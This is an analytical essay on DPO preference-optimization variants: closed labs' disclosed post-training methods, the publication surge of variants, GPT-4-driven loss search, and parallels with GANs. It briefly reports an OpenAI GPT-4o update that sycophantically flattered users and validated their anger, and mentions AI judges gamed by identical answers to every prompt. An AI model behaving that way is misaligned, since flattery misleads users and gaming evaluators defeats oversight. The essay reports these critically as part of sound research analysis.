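Hugging Face had separately arrived at similar preference data for SmolLM3. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post about the release, the Olmo team says its choice of Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B converged on nearly the same method. The losses differed, as SmolLM3 used the variant APO, while Olmo 3 kept the length-normalized DPO of Tülu 3.

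This supports the view that findings about preference data reach released models more readily than new losses do. But Olmo 3 is a single case, and an unusually favorable one, because people who wrote the paper were on the team to adapt it. If the result had come from an outside group, someone on the team would have had to believe in it and work through the same problems.

Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Olmo 3 also trails the best frontier models. Its developers could take chosen answers from another company's stronger model, which a frontier lab may not be able to do. The original experiment suggests that such a lab might not need a stronger model, but Olmo 3's developers didn't test this.

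## What is known about closed labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full training recipes, but each has described parts of its post-training. When these companies name a method of learning from preferences in their statements from 2024 to 2026, it is reinforcement learning. None of the statements mentions DPO or a variant in the training of the company's own models. Most are only a sentence or two long, so the companies may have used methods they didn't mention.

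### OpenAI's account of its own training

The fullest account from a closed lab is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. On April 25, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The post explains how OpenAI trains such updates. After SFT, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things.

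This is online training, but the description doesn't identify the algorithm, and PPO, GRPO and online DPO would all fit it.

The faulty update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to learn from this kind of data offline, but OpenAI used the ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. KTO might not have avoided the problem, because stored ratings also favor agreeable answers.

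### DPO as a product

OpenAI has used DPO openly, but on behalf of customers. On December 17, 2024, it launched Preference Fine-Tuning (OpenAI, 2024), which let companies train GPT-4o with DPO on their own preference pairs. One early tester, Rogo AI, was building an assistant for financial analysts. SFT had performed poorly on queries unlike those in its training data, while DPO raised accuracy on Rogo's own benchmark from 75% to over 80%.

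The launch shows that OpenAI had a working implementation of DPO and thought it good enough to sell. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI uses DPO to train its own models. Customers typically have a fixed set of examples and no reward model, which is the situation DPO was designed for, whereas OpenAI can generate and score as many new answers as its budget allows.

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 18, 2025), a customer guide, recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, and reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks with measurable feedback. It describes DPO as a lightweight alternative to RLHF. None of the guide's four methods is a DPO variant, although IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO had all been public for more than a year. The guide suggests starting with $\beta$ around 1, but its example uses 0.1, the default from the 2023 DPO paper.

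OpenAI is closing its entire self-serve fine-tuning platform, including DPO. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start training jobs after January 6, 2027. Because the closure isn't specific to DPO, it doesn't imply that OpenAI rejected the method.

Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service Google sells that lets customers fine-tune Gemini models with reward functions they write themselves. The service is no better evidence of how Google trains Gemini than OpenAI's product is of how OpenAI trains GPT.

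### Google's reports

Google has been more specific about its own training. *Gemma* (2024) describes small open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, that Google built from its Gemini research. Google collected pairs of answers ranked by human raters and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on them, "similarly to Gemini". It then trained the policy against that reward model with what it calls a novel reinforcement learning algorithm.

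The report dates from March 2024, five months after researchers at Google DeepMind introduced IPO. Google therefore chose reinforcement learning even for models of a size that other developers mostly trained with DPO.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), published in July, lists SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as training stages for its main models. Google increased the computing power for reinforcement learning, with a focus on verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models, and changed the algorithm to keep longer runs stable. The reward-modeling stage doesn't by itself rule out DPO, because Meta trained a reward model for Llama 3 and still used DPO to train the policy.

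Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) still lists human-preference data among the post-training data and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures.

The choice of preference algorithm may matter less for safety than one would expect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update, that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team was surprised by this result and doesn't claim that it holds for other companies' models.

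### Anthropic's shrinking descriptions

Anthropic (2026) summarizes the training of each Claude model on its Transparency Hub. The summaries became less specific during 2026:

| Model | Release | Post-training methods named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Human feedback, AI feedback and training of character traits |
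| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AI feedback and training of character traits |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | None beyond "post-training and fine-tuning" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Sep 2026 | None beyond "post-training" |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Oct 2026 | None beyond "post-training" |

These changes in wording are poor evidence of changes in training. The lists for the first three models are explicitly incomplete, so Anthropic may well have used human feedback for Sonnet 4.6 too.

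Some people count DPO as a form of RLHF, and Lambert defended that usage in a December 2023 post on Interconnects. Under that usage, a company that trained a model with DPO could truthfully say it had used RLHF.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, is more precise. Dated July 23, it covers Claude Opus 5 and says the training data included "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". This fits ordinary RLHF with a reward model, but the summary doesn't name an algorithm or list the other stages.

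### What the EU summaries can reveal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary need not describe their algorithms, so this new source of information reveals little about DPO. Google (2026) repeats in its July summary for Gemini that post-training used reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2, mentions neither preference data nor any training algorithm.

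*GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and the Swiss model Apertus an A and an A+. DeepSeek-V4 scores lower than all of them, with two D+ grades, even though DeepSeek has published a detailed account of how it trained the model, so a developer's openness about its methods can differ from its openness about its data.

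### Testimony from practitioners

Most of the other evidence comes from Lambert, who talks to people inside the large labs. In the December 2023 post, Lambert wrote that, "based on many conversations", leading labs clearly keep reward-model training separate from policy training. The sources are anonymous, and DPO was only about six months old at the time, but Google's reports have since confirmed this separation at Google.

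Lambert's post also suggests why a lab might want the separation. A reward can come from running code or a toxicity classifier as easily as from human comparisons, and he wasn't sure that such scores would work as well once converted into pairs for DPO. OpenAI's 2025 account of mixing many reward signals is consistent with that concern. Meta's researchers and Alibaba later partly answered it by building useful DPO pairs from automatically checked answers.

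A reader of Interconnects who asked for papers showing that PPO beats DPO was told that such evidence was mostly "behind closed doors of big companies". By mid-2024, Lambert had reported off-the-record claims in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that PPO can outperform DPO by "well more than 5% on average".

Lambert was wary of the figure because nobody had said which benchmarks it referred to. The Allen Institute's comparison of PPO and DPO (Ivison and colleagues) was partly an attempt to check it. In the results Lambert highlights, switching a 13-billion-parameter model from DPO to PPO raised its score by 1.2 points, less than switching to better preference data did.

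This doesn't refute the rumor, because the team had built its PPO code in a few weeks and the labs had larger models and more experience. But Meta tried both methods at large scale for Llama 3 and reported that DPO did better, so well-resourced developers did not all reach the same conclusion.

In a 2026 lecture, Lambert argued that most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance than DPO, and that DPO may help less in "cleaner" recipes. Lambert labels these views as hypotheses in the slides, which is reasonable because Lambert knows the field well but has not claimed to have seen the closed labs' experiments.

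DPO's inventors were more reluctant to rank the methods. Interconnects recounts a public argument that began in November 2023, when the researcher Raj Ammanabrolu said that DPO was poorly suited to initial RLHF training because it lacks exploration and a reward. Eric Mitchell, who co-invented DPO, defended it against the theoretical criticisms in the IPO paper and proposed ways to regularize it. Rafael Rafailov listed experiments that people should run in the open before declaring any algorithm better. Archit Sharma then compared DPO, IPO and cDPO on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers and found them fairly similar. In this exchange, none of the four reported what a closed lab was doing.

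### Three separate claims

The evidence differs for three claims that people often treat as one: that closed labs do not use offline variants, that they tested and rejected these variants, and that they considered the problem obsolete before academics did.

OpenAI and Google describe online reinforcement learning as a main part of post-training, and Anthropic says that it uses preference data during reinforcement learning. An offline variant is therefore unlikely to be central to their recipes, though one could still have a small role that nobody has mentioned.

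NVIDIA's published outline of Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, lists SFT and two kinds of reinforcement learning. Lambert attributes another, offline stage to that month's Nemotron 3 release. This stage, called mixed preference optimization, combines DPO with the variant BCO. If that is right, an unusually open developer omitted a variant from its outline, and a closed lab's one-sentence description could omit far more.

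Open recipes are an unreliable guide to what closed labs do. Most open recipes used DPO in 2024, so inferring Google's method from them would have given the wrong answer. The leading open recipes since 2025 more closely match what the closed labs say. But open developers often train on answers from other companies' models, which, according to Lambert, makes DPO more useful to them than to a lab that generates its own data.

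Google is the only closed lab documented to have tested the variants, and no document shows that any closed lab rejected them after testing. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training using IPO's loss, and Spangher and colleagues at Google Research later tested IPO and KTO among other algorithms. Both studies used mostly small models. No document links either study to a decision about Gemini, and Google had described Gemma's reinforcement learning before either paper appeared.

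The only evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic is the off-the-record testimony, which compares PPO with plain DPO and doesn't mention the variants. A lab may have rejected DPO without ever trying variants such as SimPO.

Where researchers work is weak evidence of which methods a closed lab uses. IPO came from Google DeepMind, yet Google used reinforcement learning for Gemma. Job moves are even weaker evidence. A lab that hires someone who wrote a DPO paper gains that person's knowledge of the method, but it may have hired them for their general skill at training models.

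No statement from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shows that closed labs considered offline preference optimization obsolete before academics did, and some evidence suggests they didn't. Google's researchers were still publishing comparisons of offline losses in 2024 and of many preference algorithms in 2025. OpenAI began selling DPO in December 2024 and was still recommending it for some tasks six months later. Learning from preferences had not become obsolete either, since Google and Anthropic both reported using preference data in July 2026.

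The documents fit a simpler explanation, which is that a lab with a working reinforcement learning system had little need for a less resource-intensive substitute like DPO, and even less for improvements to it. OpenAI already had reward models and reinforcement learning in 2022, before DPO existed. Such a lab could have ignored the variants without ever deciding that the problem was solved or no longer worth studying.

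## Why so many variants were published

The best-supported explanation for the number of DPO variants is that they were easy to write and cheap to test. A researcher could write a new loss in a line or two of code and test it for a few hundred dollars a run. Publication incentives probably contributed, but the evidence for that is indirect. DPO also had real faults that gave people good reasons to modify it.

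### How many variants there are

The answer depends on what one counts. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in mid-2024 that TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, already had seven loss functions for its DPO trainer alone. Later lists are longer:

| List | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, mid-2024 | Loss functions in TRL's DPO trainer | 7 |
| Survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, work to September 2025 | Objectives in a table of selected variants, besides PPO and DPO | At least 19 |
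| Li, March 2026 | Variants compared with DPO | 19 |
| Li, March 2026 | All post-training algorithms in one codebase, online ones included | 51 |
| Survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues, March 2025 | Works on DPO sorted into categories | About 168 |

The largest count comes from the reference list of Liu and colleagues' survey, also called *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The survey sorts references 42 to 209, about 168 works, into categories. About 74 concern data, 49 the learning framework, 20 constraints such as the reference model, and 25 properties of the trained model such as length bias. The total overstates the number of new losses because it includes DPO itself, studies that only analyze DPO, and new ways of collecting data. Another sign of crowding is that the survey describes three different methods called CPO and three called SPO.

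Li dates all 19 variants to 2024, the year after DPO, although IPO first appeared in October 2023. The four best-known variants all appeared at conferences in 2024: IPO at AISTATS, KTO at ICML, ORPO at EMNLP and SimPO at NeurIPS. Because these are the best known, their success is weak evidence of how often conferences accepted variant papers in general. The lists above all omit variants that people tried and abandoned.

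### Cheap runs and short code

The DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 10 hours on eight H100 chips, or 80 GPU-hours, which would cost about $240 at Li's estimate of about $3 per GPU-hour. The runs in Li's own study were cheaper. About 240 of them took roughly 235 GPU-hours in total, or $705, though many of the models had only 1.5 billion parameters.

Studying a new loss is also cheaper than studying new data. GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3's preference data cost about $10,000, roughly 40 times as much as the computing for its DPO run. A team that reuses UltraFeedback and the SimPO team's released models doesn't have to pay for labels or baselines. Online methods are more expensive because they generate answers during training, a step that offline variants skip. Xiao, Wang and colleagues' survey cites a finding that this step takes about 70% of the time in online training.

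The code is also short. Lambert describes a variant as "often a one-line change". In Li's framework, adding an algorithm only requires writing its loss function, because all the methods share the code for loading models, handling data and evaluating results.

A new loss function also suits a research paper because a researcher can hold the model and data fixed, change one term and have a complete experiment. Geng and Lambert call 2023 and 2024 the period of the "Algorithm Zoo" and point out that researchers study preference tuning on its own.

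Testing whether the new term helps costs far more. Gorbatovski and colleagues spent about 650 GPU-days comparing eight methods with careful tuning. That is about 15,600 GPU-hours, enough compute for about 195 DPO runs like Tülu 3's. So proposing a variant costs hundreds of dollars, while comparing it fairly with its rivals can cost tens of thousands. Because of this difference, researchers acting in good faith could still publish many poorly tested variants.

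Cost can't be the whole explanation, though. DPO made studies of data cheaper too, and nothing forced people to work on the loss.

### Losses written by GPT-4

Inventing a loss became easy enough to automate. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 do it in a loop:

1. They showed GPT-4 the code for several existing losses and the score each had achieved.
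2. GPT-4 wrote a new loss as a short Python function of four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and the reference model.
3. A program checked that the function ran properly. If it didn't, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
4. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the new loss, at DPO's settings, and scored it on MT-Bench.
5. They gave GPT-4 the score and asked for another loss.

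After trying about 100 losses, they listed the seven best in a table and tested those on other tasks, including AlpacaEval 2. The table also includes two DPO models, one they trained and one Hugging Face had released. Their training code was designed to reproduce the Hugging Face model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Lu and colleagues' run | 7.888 | 12.8 |
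| DPO, Hugging Face's model | 7.810 | 14.7 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 13.6 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.6 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 12.3 |
| LRML, renamed DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 10.7 |

The seven losses were listed because they beat DPO on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2, which was not used in the search, four of the seven beat Lu and colleagues' own DPO model and only three beat Hugging Face's. The model trained with the best loss on MT-Bench was the second-worst in the table on AlpacaEval 2. DiscoPOP, the loss Lu and colleagues promoted, beat their DPO model by 0.028 points on MT-Bench, while the two DPO models differed by 0.078.

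DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, one of the unused entries in the catalogue of classification losses. With $z = \beta h$ and $\tau = 0.05$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DiscoPOP}} = \big(1 - \sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\, e^{-z}$$

The search used $\beta = 0.05$. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the loss is 0.847. It then rises to 0.878 at a margin of about 1.4, before falling to 0.777 at the worked pair's margin of 5. The first updates therefore push the policy toward the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues noticed this rise and suggested that it might help by adding randomness. But it can also do harm, as in a test where the model was supposed to write positive film reviews and DiscoPOP with $\beta = 0.01$ got stuck writing mostly negative ones.

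GPT-4 could produce about 100 preference-optimization losses, several of which scored as well as published methods, so it is hard to call a new loss of this kind much of an intellectual contribution. The search was still worth doing, because DiscoPOP did reasonably well on tasks it had not been selected for, and a person might never have tried a loss with that shape.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) automates a different part of the objective. It tunes a family of functions on simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, then applies the result to language models. The paper proposes pairing its learned component with DiscoPOP's loss, which would create another variant.

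### Novelty and better scores

One explanation for the number of variants is that reviewers want a new method and a higher score. A paper reporting that a new loss made no difference is hard to publish, so researchers write up only their successes, and readers see a steady series of improvements.

Chance alone could account for many of the published variants. Suppose 100 teams each test a useless variant against DPO, and every score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the largest that the SimPO paper reports on AlpacaEval 2. About 16 teams would find that their variant beat DPO by more than 2 points, with an average lead of about 3 points. If only those 16 published, the literature would contain 16 useless variants with gains about as large as those that variant papers still reported in 2026. The real noise could be smaller, because the models answer the same questions,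 or larger, because training runs differ. Lu and colleagues' search followed the same process, but its unsuccessful attempts are visible. If 100 separate teams had tested those losses, nobody would know about the 90 or so that did worse.

Lu and colleagues' choice of which loss to promote also hints at a preference for novelty. They chose DiscoPOP over PADLL, citing DiscoPOP's performance and its "unconventional properties". PADLL is DPO's loss multiplied by 0.9, or by 0.45 if the margin is negative. It beat DiscoPOP on MT-Bench and on both the raw and length-controlled win rates against GPT-4, but a lightly reweighted DPO would have made a less interesting paper. The choice is defensible, since DiscoPOP did better on some other tests and the aim was to explore unfamiliar losses.

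The chat benchmarks usually used to evaluate these methods also make success easier to show. Liu and colleagues followed SimPO's training setup but tested DPO and eight other methods on six benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. All nine methods lowered the average score of Mistral's chat model, which was 34.9% before this training. Only RRHF raised the average of Llama 3's chat model, by 0.1 points. SimPO lowered the two averages by 1.2 and 0.8 points, although in its own paper it had raised both models' AlpacaEval 2 scores by 15 points or more. Chat benchmarks are a reasonable way to evaluate chat training, but a team that had relied on these other six would have had little improvement to report.

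An algorithm can score higher without working as intended. In Li's comparison, the training loss of one variant, SPPO, diverged to 84, yet its models averaged 2.8 points above DPO on GSM8K. That lead was not statistically significant, but a team that ran the experiment once and didn't check the loss curve could have reported it as a success.

All this is evidence that the literature could have filled up with false improvements, but it doesn't show what reviewers did. Leading conferences also accept some negative results. ICML accepted Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO beat DPO, and NeurIPS accepted a similarly negative study of image generators. But those papers were large comparisons of well-known methods, and a student whose one new loss fails can't write that kind of paper about that failure alone.

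### What outsiders could not see

Secrecy may also explain why there were so many variants. If researchers outside the leading labs don't know what problems those labs have, they will work on the problems they can see, such as those in DPO's published loss. Lambert's mid-2024 post in Interconnects supports part of this explanation. He described open developers' engineering tools as disconnected from the techniques that companies used, and reported that some prominent people in the field considered all the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken.

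Lab secrecy doesn't explain the timing very well. Meta published Llama 3's recipe in July 2024, which used DPO with two small changes, and DeepSeek published R1's in January 2025, which listed no DPO stage. New variants still kept appearing into 2026, with much the same experiments.

Some of the work on variants came from companies that train large language models. IPO came from Google DeepMind, whose researchers were better placed than most to know what a frontier lab needed. Alibaba researchers co-wrote both surveys titled *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, although the company's published Qwen recipes used none of the variants' loss functions.

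Outsiders could also find useful problems without inside knowledge. Lambert's group built RewardBench, the first general test of reward models, and he wrote in Interconnects that people at Apple, Google, Nvidia and Cohere, among others, had used it, partly because it filled an entirely empty niche. Lambert is describing his own project, but the contrast with DPO losses is still informative, since that niche was already very crowded by then.

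### Earlier floods in other fields

Research on image generation followed a similar pattern. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing networks, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers proposed many new GAN losses after 2014. At Google Brain, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared leading versions in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. None consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper. Lucic and colleagues concluded that improvements may come more from tuning and larger computing budgets than from fundamental changes to the algorithm.

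Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) suggested in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* that there were so many GAN losses because GANs were successful but notoriously hard to train, and nobody had a good measure of how they failed. Similarly, DPO worked well enough to attract people but was sensitive to its settings. Its success was usually measured by an AI judge, which could be fooled by giving the same answer to every prompt.

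Other fields have had similar corrections. In metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim's *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found flaws in many papers' experiments and concluded that the real improvement over several years had been marginal at best. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig's *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2021) compared 15 optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. Newer optimizers did not consistently beat Adam, from 2014, and trying several optimizers at default settings worked about as well as tuning one.

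Li draws the parallel with GANs and suggests that the pattern may apply to modified losses in general. The parallel is loose, because Lucic and colleagues found that methods perform similarly when researchers tune them thoroughly, while Li ran each variant at fixed settings. Li's results spread over more than 15 points, mostly because some variants did worse than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues did tune their methods, so their study is a closer match to the GAN work. They still found one difference, between pairwise and pointwise losses, that held up in several tests.

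These precedents make secrecy look less important, because many GAN variants appeared even though researchers at large companies published their methods. They don't show that bad incentives were responsible. Each of these fields had the same publication system, but each was also popular and easy to enter, so either explanation could account for the number of variants.

### The case for the variants

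DPO had real faults that needed fixing. Likelihood displacement can undo safety training, and length bias makes models wordy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues' survey also reports that DPO's implicit reward generalizes worse than a separate reward model. In five tests on unfamiliar kinds of data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at worst. One remedy for DPO's faults was the log-likelihood term in Llama 3.

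This defence justifies the first few papers on each fault better than the later ones. Liu and colleagues list at least six ways to correct length bias. Six attempts at a hard problem are reasonable if the later ones build on the earlier ones, but finding out which works requires comparisons like SimPO's, which included the earlier correction R-DPO.

A stronger argument is that nobody could have known in advance which modification would matter. GRPO is PPO without the critic, one of several such simplifications that also include RLOO, ReMax and REINFORCE++. It became a standard method for training reasoning models, although removing the critic from PPO sounds no more promising than removing the reference model from DPO. A field that discouraged all small changes to known algorithms would avoid the duplicates but also lose the occasional important method like GRPO.

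Lambert made a related point in Interconnects: a new academic field should be expected to broaden before it advances, because many people are making their first contribution. But he argued that better open models would require deeper work on fewer algorithms and datasets, and he expected the best academics to distinguish themselves through work on data.

Someone who writes a first paper on a DPO variant plausibly learns to derive a loss, train a model and run an evaluation, skills that carry over to other work. They would learn much the same skills from a first paper on preference data, so this benefit is hard to credit to the variants in particular. The benefit to small developers is easier to document. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with APO and LG trained EXAONE 4.0 with SimPER, and neither had to invent its own loss.

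Enthusiasm may explain some of the variants. Lambert recalls that working on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025 or tool use in 2026. Excitement like that attracts many researchers to a topic whether or not reviewers reward their work.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Nobody has shown that publication incentives are why so many variants were published. Showing this would require evidence that could distinguish this explanation from healthy exploration.

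Conference reviews are the most obvious evidence on whether novelty drove acceptance. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. If novelty mattered, papers with a new loss should have received better scores than equally careful papers that retested old ones. One could also train models with the variants from accepted and rejected papers under equal conditions. If the accepted variants had reported larger gains but turned out no better, that would be fairly direct evidence that reviewers selected for lucky or inflated results.

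Records of abandoned experiments would help even more. Under healthy exploration, a researcher's unpublished variants should mostly have failed convincing tests, whereas bad incentives would lead to many published variants having equally poor results on benchmarks that their papers left out. A conference could also accept some papers based on their experimental plans, before anyone knows the results. If far more of those papers than ordinary variant papers reported no improvement, the difference would roughly measure how many failures usually go unpublished.

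If researchers were exploring, they should have tuned their baselines better or changed topic once retests showed how small and inconsistent the gains were. Many did move to reinforcement learning, but they may have been following frontier practice and fashion, which had moved the same way. In 2026, Fan et al. and Saini et al. were still presenting new losses with gains of a few points on AlpacaEval 2. This fits the incentive explanation slightly better than the exploration one, though two papers are a very small sample.
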